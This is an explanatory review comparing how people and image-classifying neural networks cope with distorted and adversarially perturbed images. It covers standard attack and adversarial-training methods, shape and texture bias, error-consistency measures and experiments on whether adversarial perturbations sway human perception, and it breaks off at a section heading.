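# Generalisation and adversarial robustness in brains and neural networks, and whether brain-inspired models are more trustworthy

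## What generalisation and adversarial robustness mean, and why both fields study them

A system for recognising objects generalises if it performs well on inputs that were not in the data it learned from. It is adversarially robust if slight changes to an input do not make it err, even when the changes were computed to cause an error. Artificial neural networks, which do most of today's computer vision, often do poorly on both, and people seem to do much better. Engineers therefore look to the brain for ways to improve the networks. Many neuroscientists use the same networks as models of the visual system, so they have to ask what the failures mean for their models.

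Suppose a person and a network both correctly identify the animal in a photograph of a panda. Adding artificial fog to the photograph visibly softens the outline and lowers the contrast. The person still recognises the panda, but the network may not. Someone can also use the network itself to compute a tiny change to each pixel. The person notices no difference, but the network labels the image as something else, often with high confidence.

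*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test set with this kind of fog and fourteen other corruptions, such as snow, blur and sensor noise. The photograph with the minute changes is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They produced such an example for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

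### Average-case and worst-case error

A network learns from a training set, which statisticians treat as a sample from a larger population of images called the training distribution. The usual test uses new images from the same distribution. An out-of-distribution image is of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as a sketch or a foggy photograph if the training set has only clear photographs.

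A good score on the usual test doesn't show which rule a system has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a toy dataset of stars and moons, in which an object's position happens to correlate with its category. A system can pass the usual test by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The pixel-counting rule would fail on a new test set with objects of random size. People classify the objects by shape, but the simple network in the example learned to use position.

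How much fog hurts a network is a question about an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

E over c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

which is the probability that the classifier f gives the right label y to a corrupted image c(x), averaged over the corruptions c. The fog does not depend on the network, and a few hundred or a few thousand samples give a decent estimate of the average.

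Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. A system is robust on a given image only if no permitted change to that image causes an error, and the number of permitted changes is astronomical. Random sampling is close to useless for testing this, because an attacker can search for errors that random trials would almost never find. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

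A network's generalisation and its adversarial robustness can differ greatly. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, with a standard deviation of 1 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the results, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes computed to cause errors, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

### How an attack finds its perturbation

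Training a network means adjusting its weights, θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y of an image x. An attack turns this round. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the attack budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size, and all the images within ε of the original form a norm ball around it.

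Most of the literature uses one of two norms. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker with an l2 budget can change many pixels slightly or a few pixels a lot. Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An l∞ budget of 4/255 therefore lets an attacker move every value in the image up or down by as many as four levels. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, describe perturbations of 3/255 as virtually imperceptible.

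Solving the maximisation takes surprisingly little machinery. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains networks, also yields the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: for every value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept only the sign of each entry and moved every value by ε in that direction. This is the fast gradient sign method, and it takes one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones:

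xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) ]

The step size is α. The symbol Π stands for projection: whenever a step leaves the norm ball, the attacker moves back to the nearest permitted image, which for the l∞ norm just means clipping each value to within ε of the original. (The name is slightly confusing, because the attack climbs the loss. It is descent on the loss with its sign flipped.)

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated images with higher loss could exist.

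### A worked example

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks that classify photographs, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Let the l∞ budget be 4/255, or about 0.0157. If the attacker uses all of it on every value, the perturbation has an l2 length of

√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 388 × 0.0157 ≈ 6.1

so 6.1 is the most l2 change that this l∞ budget permits. The reverse does not hold. An l2 budget of 6.1 would also let the attacker push 37 values all the way from 0 to 1 and leave the rest of the image alone, since √37 is about 6.1. Robustness figures under the two norms are therefore hard to compare directly. As a rough guide, an l2 budget of 3, spread evenly over the image, comes to about 2/255 per value.

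A single linear unit multiplies each value in the image by a weight and adds up the results. If every weight has the same size, say 0.01, but some are positive and some negative, an attacker who knows the signs can raise the values with positive weights and lower the others, each by 4/255. Each change moves the output by 0.000157 in the same direction, and all 150,528 together move it by about 23.6. If coin tosses decide whether each value rises or falls by the same amount, most of the contributions cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.06. The two perturbations are equally large in both norms, but the attacker's has about 388 times the effect, a factor that is again the square root of 150,528.

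Goodfellow and colleagues gave essentially this explanation for adversarial examples. They argued that deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. When an input has very many dimensions, a linear system adds up many tiny changes into one large one. As evidence, they showed that a plain linear classifier had an error rate of 1.6% when telling handwritten 3s from 7s, and 99% after a one-step attack.

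Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a linear classifier with d inputs, random noise must be on the order of √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. A similar result holds for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries do not curve too sharply. They also showed that an attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times the minimum, which may still be too small to see.

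Deep networks are nonlinear, so 388 is not a prediction for any of them. Theorists are still working on why the vulnerability is so widespread, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Training against attacks, and testing the result

An obvious defence is to train on the attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed one-step adversarial examples into the training of a digit classifier, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then put the general problem in a form that most later work has adopted:

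min over θ of E over (x, y) [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack on each training image, and the outer minimisation is the search for weights that keep the loss low despite the attack. In adversarial training, the engineer alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the engineer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. A network trained this way is called a robustly trained network, and one trained without attacks is called a standard network. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every update requires an attack first, and Mądry and colleagues found that the networks also had to be considerably larger.

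Any figure for robustness depends on a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model's structure and weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks access to the target, so they compute adversarial examples on a substitute network and try them on the target. Szegedy and colleagues computed examples on one digit-recognition network that caused an error rate of 20.3% in a different one, which made no errors under somewhat stronger random noise. But transfer attacks are weaker than white-box attacks. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, classified 64% of images correctly under transfer attack and 46% under white-box PGD. The lower figure deserves more weight because attackers may learn how a defence works.

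Even white-box tests can overestimate a defence's robustness. PGD can miss adversarial examples if its step size is poorly chosen. It may also stall because the network assigns so much probability to its answer that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, which is one form of gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack to make such failures less likely. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one of which uses a loss unaffected by rescaling the network's outputs. The third is a white-box method of a different design, and the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model and needs no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from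 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, to be supplemented with attacks designed for the particular defence.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report the accuracy of four strong robustly trained networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at an l∞ budget of 4/255. The best network labels 79.7% of unaltered images correctly and 62.3% under AutoAttack. For the weakest, the figures are 71.0% and 42.2%. These results are a real improvement on standard networks, whose accuracy attacks can cut to the level of guessing. But a nearly invisible change still makes the best network mislabel more than a fifth of the images it otherwise gets right. Rando, Zhang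 and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to norm-bounded perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

It is fair to call norm-bounded attacks a toy problem, since a real attacker has no particular reason to stay within a norm ball. Carlini and colleagues concede this but still defend studying them, because a network that fails against norm-bounded attacks will almost certainly fail against realistic ones, even though a network that withstands them may still fail in realistic conditions.

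### The ventral stream and its models

The ventral stream is the chain of visual areas in the primate brain that supports object recognition. It runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). As *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* summarises, V1 neurons respond to local edges at particular orientations, some V4 neurons respond to the curvature of an object's boundary, and IT neurons respond to more complex shapes over larger parts of the scene.

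People can report an animal in a natural scene as soon as 250 milliseconds after the picture appears. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* describes how several researchers concluded from such timings that a single forward sweep through these areas might be enough for basic recognition. Many artificial networks also pass an image forward through a series of layers, which raises the question of whether the layers correspond to the brain areas.

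To measure how closely a network resembles a brain, researchers show a monkey a set of images and record how a site in its visual cortex responds to each one. They run the same images through the network and record the activity in one layer. Then they fit a linear map, a weighted sum of the units in that layer, to predict the recorded responses, and test it on images left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses is one kind of brain-similarity score. Neurons' responses to the same image vary from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model would not reach a perfect correlation. The best attainable score is called the noise ceiling, and researchers often correct for it.

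*Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports a typical result for a network trained only to classify objects. Its earlier layers predicted V4 better, and its later layers predicted IT better. At the best layer for each area, the corrected correlations were 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V4 similarly matched a later layer than V1 did for most of the networks, but both areas matched the same layer for a few, including one with random weights. These fits are impressive for networks that weren't designed to imitate neurons, but they hold for the kinds of image in the tests. They don't show whether network and neuron would still agree on an image computed to fool the network.

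### Two claims, and what hangs on them

Engineers hope that copying the brain will make networks robust. Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bio-inspired Robustness* that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and people do not go through anything like it, so there might be a simpler way. Some results support this idea. Shao and colleagues review studies in which networks became more robust after being trained to make their internal activity more like recordings from human or monkey visual cortex, although nobody yet knows which property of the recordings is responsible.

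Neuroscientists are interested in a different claim, that robust networks are better models of the brain. Machiraju and colleagues argue that nobody can take networks seriously as models of human vision if their vulnerability to adversarial noise can't be fixed. It does not follow that removing the vulnerability makes a network more like the brain, and that claim needs separate evidence.

Either claim could be true even if the other is false. Adversarial training produces robust networks without drawing on neuroscience, and those networks might work in ways that no brain does. A faithful copy of some part of the visual system might also turn out to be fragile, if human robustness comes from somewhere else or is weaker than it appears.

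If the engineering claim is false, engineers lose a possible alternative to adversarial training. They would still face its drawbacks and its dependence on a perturbation budget that someone must choose in advance. That dependence is perhaps the bigger problem, because the hope was that a brain-like network would also resist attacks nobody had thought to specify. Anyone who had already deployed such a network because it resembled the brain would lack the protection they were relying on.

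If the scientific claim is false, neuroscientists could no longer choose between models of vision by comparing their resistance to attack. The standard networks they already use predict neural responses well but fail under attack, and in that case making them robust would not make them better models of the brain.

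## How people and networks cope with images unlike those they learned from

Comparing a person with a network on the same image takes care. A network trained on ImageNet picks one of a thousand labels, over a hundred of which are breeds of dog, while most people would just say "dog". A person can also keep looking at a difficult image, whereas most of these networks process it once, from the first layer to the last.

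Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, developed a procedure that much of the later work used. A person sees a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then 200 milliseconds of noise that limits feedback from later brain areas to earlier ones. The person then clicks on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or knife. For a network, the researchers add up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels in each category and take the category with the largest total as its answer. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

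The researchers also vary the strength of each distortion in steps, for example by lowering the contrast from 100% to 1%. They need several levels to measure how fast accuracy falls between mild distortions, on which everyone does well, and severe ones, on which everyone guesses.

### The gap in 2018

Geirhos and colleagues ran twelve such experiments and collected 82,880 responses. Most experiments had only five or six participants, but each person classified more than a thousand images in a controlled laboratory. The researchers compared the participants with three well-known networks trained on ImageNet.

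Colour changes made little difference to people or networks. People did slightly better than the networks on low-contrast images, and much better on images with pixel noise, blur or rotation. As the noise grew, people's answers stayed spread over the 16 categories, while one network, ResNet-152, labelled nearly every image a bottle.

Geirhos and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to put distorted images into the training data. Each network they trained from scratch easily beat the human participants on the distortion it had trained on, but the networks did poorly on others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing on uniform noise. Training on more distortions didn't help much, as networks trained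 on eight at once scored 11 to 14% on the type of noise that the researchers had left out, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that type.

Later work is slightly more encouraging, which matters because nobody can train a network on every possible distortion. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, took six networks that had already learned from clear photographs and trained them further on a few hundred images with Gaussian noise, in which the random amounts follow a bell curve. The networks became much better at recognising objects in three other kinds of noise, including impulse noise, a close relative of salt-and-pepper noise. They improved little or not at all on most of the other distortions in the set, such as blur. Training on one kind of noise may have helped with the others because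 they all mainly disturb fine detail, so a network that has learned to give fine detail less weight can cope with any of them. Learning from clear photographs first may also have helped, since the 2018 networks had not done so.

### Shape, texture and the cue-conflict test

Another explanation for the gap was that networks relied on texture, such as fur or brickwork, while people relied on shape. This would explain much of the gap, because noise obscures surface detail long before it hides an outline.

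Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 with cue-conflict images. They used a style-transfer algorithm to give the object in one picture the texture of another object, for instance a boat with the texture of a chair. Answering "boat" counts as a shape decision and answering "chair" as a texture decision. Shape bias is the share of shape decisions when the shape and texture belong to different categories. Ten people took part, and the full test had 1,280 images. People mostly went by shape. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and were then the usual design, tended to go by texture.

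The result became a standard way of describing how human and machine vision differ, but *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found several faults in the test. The "texture" that the algorithm transferred also included colour and bits of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so the images contained more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category. The buttons that people clicked showed silhouettes, which may have nudged anyone undecided towards shape.

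Burgert and colleagues also argued that the cue a system prefers when cues conflict is weak evidence of what it needs in an ordinary photograph. So they weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the squares, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt the overall outline and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. They smoothed away texture with a filter that kept most edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified these versions of 800 photographs. The table gives their accuracy as a percentage of what each achieved on the originals.

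| | Outline disrupted (3 × 3) | Local shape disrupted (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Shuffling the squares cut the basic ResNet-50's accuracy to 28% of its original level. The texture inside each square survives shuffling, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like ResNet-50 rely mostly on local shape.

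The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks, though. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape signal. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle simply because the shuffle removes more. They acknowledge that their methods reduce each feature without eliminating it, and that shuffling creates artificial edges that could themselves mislead a network.

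Comparing rows is safer because people and networks saw the same images. People kept more of their accuracy than the basic ResNet-50 in every column. As originally observed, these networks also follow texture more often than people do when texture and shape conflict. But the idea that a preference for texture is built into convolutional networks no longer looks tenable. Both ResNet-50s have the same architecture, and a better training recipe was enough to raise the figure for local shape from 28% to 62%.

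### Measuring whether two observers make the same mistakes

Accuracy can't reveal whether two systems work in the same way. A person and a network might both get 80% of a set of images right and fail on completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed a measure called error consistency. It starts from observed agreement, the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Two accurate observers will often agree by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement to expect from two independent observers with the same accuracies, p₁ and p₂:

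expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers each classify 100 images and each get 80 right. By chance they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 76 of the 100 images, then

κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25

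The observers share 8 of their 20 errors, compared with the 4 expected by chance. κ would be 1 if they shared all 20 and −0.25 if they shared none.

A κ of zero is good evidence that two observers use different strategies. A high κ is weaker evidence that they use the same one, because different procedures can produce the same output, just as two sorting algorithms return the same list. The measure also ignores which wrong answer an observer gave, so calling a cat a dog counts the same as calling it a truck.

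On the cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068, only slightly above chance, between a person and a ResNet-50. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann also tested CORnet-S, a brain-inspired model with recurrent connections, which let a layer process its own earlier output. Its designers had presented it as the best current model of the primate ventral stream, partly because it predicted neural activity well. Its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with the ResNet-50, so its pattern of errors was typical of a convolutional network and no closer to that of people.

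### What larger training sets changed

By 2021, researchers had many more kinds of network to test. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with noise or blur. The best models now matched or beat people on most sets.

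The largest improvements came from more training data. ImageNet training uses about a million images, while the most accurate models had learned from between 14 million and 940 million. One of these, Noisy Student, was trained on 300 million images and was much more accurate than people overall. Architecture had a smaller effect. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch influence every other, did better than convolutional networks trained on the same number of images. But convolutional networks trained on far more data did better than a small transformer trained only on ImageNet.

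Geirhos and colleagues tested five networks with increasing amounts of adversarial training, and the more a network had, the worse it performed on randomly distorted images. Rotating an image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. But the same networks had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the other models, and this bias rose steadily with the amount of adversarial training. Adversarial training can therefore make a network's shape bias more like people's and protect it against small attacks, while making it worse at ordinary generalisation.

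The results for errors were more mixed than those for accuracy. On five of the 17 sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were still more robust than the networks, and more accurate models made more human-like errors. On sketches, a few models with very large training sets agreed more with people than with standard networks. On the other 12 sets, where models had overtaken people, more accurate models did not have higher error consistency with people.

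Most networks made much the same errors, even when their designs had little in common. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts. They found that two very different networks trained on one dataset agreed more than two networks of identical design trained on different datasets. If they are right, a new architecture, even one that copies the brain's wiring, won't do much to make a network's errors more like people's while the training data stays the same.

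CLIP, which learned to match 400 million web images with their captions, came closest to people across all the measures. The reason isn't clear, but some combination of objective, architecture and data seems to be responsible. Noisy Student had a training set of similar size but low error consistency with people. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's objective did poorly on unusual images, and one trained on ImageNet with labels supplied by CLIP gained no robustness.

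### Vision-language models and the remaining difference

The 2021 averages mix easy conditions with nearly impossible ones. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data, ranking each distortion by how hard people found it. Their score is the drop in people's average accuracy from clean to distorted images, on a log-odds scale, divided by the spread of accuracy on clean images. This puts blur and noise on a common scale, although their settings can't be compared directly. In 11 of 65 conditions, people did not do significantly better than guessing. Agreement about errors means very little there, so Xu and colleagues left the most extreme group of conditions out of the comparison with models.

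The ranking of models depended on how distorted the images were. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers did. Under severe distortion the order reversed, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blur and uniform noise. The vision-language models in the study, CLIP and the related BLIP, learn from images and text together and stayed near the top in both ranges. No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agree with one another. Xu and colleagues caution that the model families differ in training as well as architecture, so the cause of these patterns remains unclear.

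There is less evidence of this kind about chatbots that accept images. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) reports that recent ones describe pictures much as people do. Older models did worse on the same dataset than the lowest-ranked human descriptions. But describing a scene is a different task from naming an object in a distorted image.

### Have people simply seen more fog?

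The 2018 comparison may not have tested whether people generalise better than networks. People have spent their lives looking through rain, fog and dirty windows, while the networks had been trained almost entirely on clear photographs, so people may have done better because they had more practice.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that people can recognise objects through a shower of confetti the first time they see one, and that nobody meets most of the exact distortions in the experiments outside a laboratory. This is a fair answer to the claim that people only recognise what they have practised, but it doesn't settle how much practice contributes. Someone who has driven through snow, for example, has seen something a bit like pixel noise. As Xu and colleagues note, people have no defined set of training images, so there is no clear sense in which an image lies outside it. Ranking distortions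 by how hard people find them makes the tests comparable, but it can't remove the difference in experience between people and networks.

The same objection now applies to the networks. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched 400 million web images of the kind used to train recent models and easily found pictures with noise, blur and bad weather like those in Hendrycks and Dietterich's test set. A model trained on such images may do well on blurred photographs either because it generalises or because it saw many of them in training. Some of the progress reported in 2021 may therefore not reflect better generalisation.

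Li and colleagues responded by inventing six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, one breaks it into bent vertical lines, and one covers it with stickers cut from other images. The others add geometric shapes, digital glitches or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Nineteen people classified the distorted images in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each one instead of the usual 200 milliseconds.

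The best models were about level with the best people on the mosaics, lines and glitches, although people beat every model on the most severe version of the lines. On the other three distortions, the best model was far ahead of the best person. These comparisons use the top performer in each condition from 58 vision models and 19 people, so the models had more chances to produce a top score, but that seems unlikely to explain the large gaps. Individual models still had clear weaknesses. One large model trained on web images got 99.8% of the undistorted photographs right but only 24.6% of those with stickers. After training on the six distortions, it got 67.4% of the sticker images right, so those images contained usable information that it had previously missed.

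This is the best evidence so far that networks can match or beat people on distortions that were probably new to both, but the networks don't seem to do it the way people do. Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use cues such as background pixels. The claim that people generalise better than networks across the board is therefore out of date. People and networks still fail on different images, though, so a person who finds an image easy can't assume that a network will too.

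### What practice does for people

If human robustness comes partly from experience, more experience should improve it. Jang and Tong tested this by training 20 adults in four sessions of about an hour each. In each trial, an object slowly emerged from Gaussian noise, and the participant stopped the sequence when ready to name the object. Before and after training, they measured how much noise each person could tolerate and still recognise a briefly shown object. People tolerated more noise after training, even though every test image was new to them.

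A second experiment tested whether practice had made people better at ignoring noise in general or had taught them what particular kinds of object look like in noise. Sixteen people practised only on animals and another 16 only on inanimate objects, such as sofas and teapots. Everyone then took a test with new pictures of both. All 16 people in the animal group improved on animals, and 13 of the 16 in the other group improved on objects. Neither group improved significantly on the categories it had not practised.

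Unlike people, standard networks given the same training improved on both groups of categories, though more on the one they had practised. Jang and Tong then trained the networks on all the categories with moderate noise, until they were about as robust as people had been at the start. After that, further training with heavy noise helped only with the practised categories, as it had for people. The general improvement arose mainly in the networks' early layers and the category-specific improvement in the later ones.

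Jang and Tong take this as a sign that everyday life had already taught their participants to handle noise in general, leaving only category-specific knowledge to gain. If so, part of the human advantage in 2018 came from richer experience, and networks might acquire it from suitable training images. The two researchers have also pursued this idea by training networks on a mixture of clear and blurred pictures. However, the experiment can't rule out that people are born with a general tolerance for noise, which would produce the same pattern. It also tested people only with Gaussian noise, so it doesn't show whether practising with noise improves recognition of blurred images.

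## Whether adversarial images can change what people see

In a white-box attack on a network, the attacker reads the network's weights and computes the gradient of its loss. Nobody can do this to a person, so a researcher who wants to fool people has to compute the perturbation on a network that stands in for the human visual system and hope that it also fools them. This is a transfer attack, which is weaker than a white-box attack even between networks.

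The usual comparison between people and networks is uneven because the adversarial images were designed to fool the network. White-box attacks can reduce a standard network to guessing, while people hardly react to the same images. This may mean that human vision is robust, or only that the network was a poor model of it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, acknowledge both possibilities and explain why the answer matters to engineers. If the brain does resist such attacks, it proves that a robust visual system is possible. If the brain is vulnerable too, engineers might do better to design systems that stay secure even when one component is fooled.

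### Brief glimpses of altered images

Elsayed and colleagues computed each perturbation against ten convolutional networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. To make the networks process images more like a person, they added a layer in front of each one that blurs the image increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does. The l∞ budget was 32/255, large enough to notice on a screen, but the researchers judged that someone with unlimited time would still name the original object.

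The 38 participants saw each image for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. They then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. Some images carried a perturbation designed to make networks choose the wrong category. Others carried the same kind of perturbation turned upside down, which adds just as much noise but no longer lines up with the picture. The researchers had set aside two networks for testing. The upright perturbations fooled these networks 57 to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of their answers.

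People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on images with flipped perturbations. The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment of the same design and size in which adversarial images raised the error rate by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control.

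Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which both answers were wrong. They might show an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. Participants picked the perturbation's target category more often than chance. But they had to guess because neither answer was right, so the result shows that a perturbation can influence a guess, not that anyone saw a dog. The extra mistakes in the main trials are better evidence about perception because the right answer was available. Even there, people who see an image for 63 milliseconds will often be unsure and guess.

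Giving people more time removes most of their errors. When Veerabadran and colleagues let 50 people look at the cat and dog pictures for as long as they liked, the error rate was 13.5% with adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. They accept that some of the remaining difference might be because the adversarial perturbation covers a part of the picture that people need, such as an edge of the face.

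### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested people on images that other researchers had made to fool networks without considering human vision. Many were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. In the first experiment, participants saw 48 of these, learned that a machine had labelled each one, and chose which of two labels it had given. They chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a harder version that showed all 48 labels at once, 88% of participants matched the machine more often than chance. When the researchers didn't mention a machine and just asked what the picture was, 90% did so.

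The last two figures count participants, not answers. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant agreed with the network on about 10% of the images, against 2% by chance. Anyone who matched the network on two of the 48 images had counted as agreeing with it. By that standard, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed with it. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on half of the images.

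Agreement was still above chance, so Dujmović and colleagues looked for the reason. They offered people four labels for each of ten images, including the network's own label, which it had chosen from a thousand with more than 99% confidence. When the other three labels were random, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of the images. The researchers also tried alternatives that fitted the visible features. For example, the network called a pattern containing a bright orange curve a volcano, and the alternatives were lighter, missile and table lamp. With these labels, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

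People seem to have guessed sensibly, mostly using colour and simple shapes to rule out implausible labels. Zhou and Firestone don't claim much more than this about perception. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and that a network's output can't reflect this difference because the network must always pick a label. This is a reasonable defence of networks, whose strange answers may sometimes be the best labels available. But it also means that we can learn little from the experiments about whether an adversarial image can make a person see the wrong object. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labels as a gibbon after an invisible change to its pixels.

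### Small biases without time pressure

Veerabadran and colleagues went back to subtle perturbations of ordinary photographs and removed the time limit. In each of three experiments, between 389 and 396 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given category. For example, both might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials the question was which omelette looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. People's choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the copy that looked more distorted.

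The l∞ budgets ran from 2/255 to 16/255, a range that engineers also use. In the omelette type of experiment, people chose the predicted copy 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over these budgets. The bias was detectable even at 2/255, where they chose the predicted copy on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%.

Participants in these experiments did not mistake an omelette for a cat. In a separate test, people made few errors when naming single adversarial images, even at 16/255, and the account by Google DeepMind (2024), where much of the team worked, stresses that people still see the original object clearly. The participants were answering a question with no right answer, so in a sense they were guessing here as well. But their guesses tended to match the networks' answers, even though the perturbations looked like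 noise and participants had plenty of time to inspect the images. The visual system must therefore pick up some of the information in the perturbation, although this has very little influence on what people report seeing.

The network used to compute the perturbations didn't have to be built like a brain for them to influence people. Perturbations computed on a convolutional network and on a vision transformer biased people's choices to 51.5% and 52.5% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. When people chose directly between the two kinds of image, they preferred the transformer's, even though its long-range comparisons between image patches have no obvious counterpart in the visual cortex. The transformer's perturbations tended to follow edges in the photograph more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same statistical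 patterns in natural images, and that similar wiring can't be the main explanation.

### Perturbations from robustly trained networks

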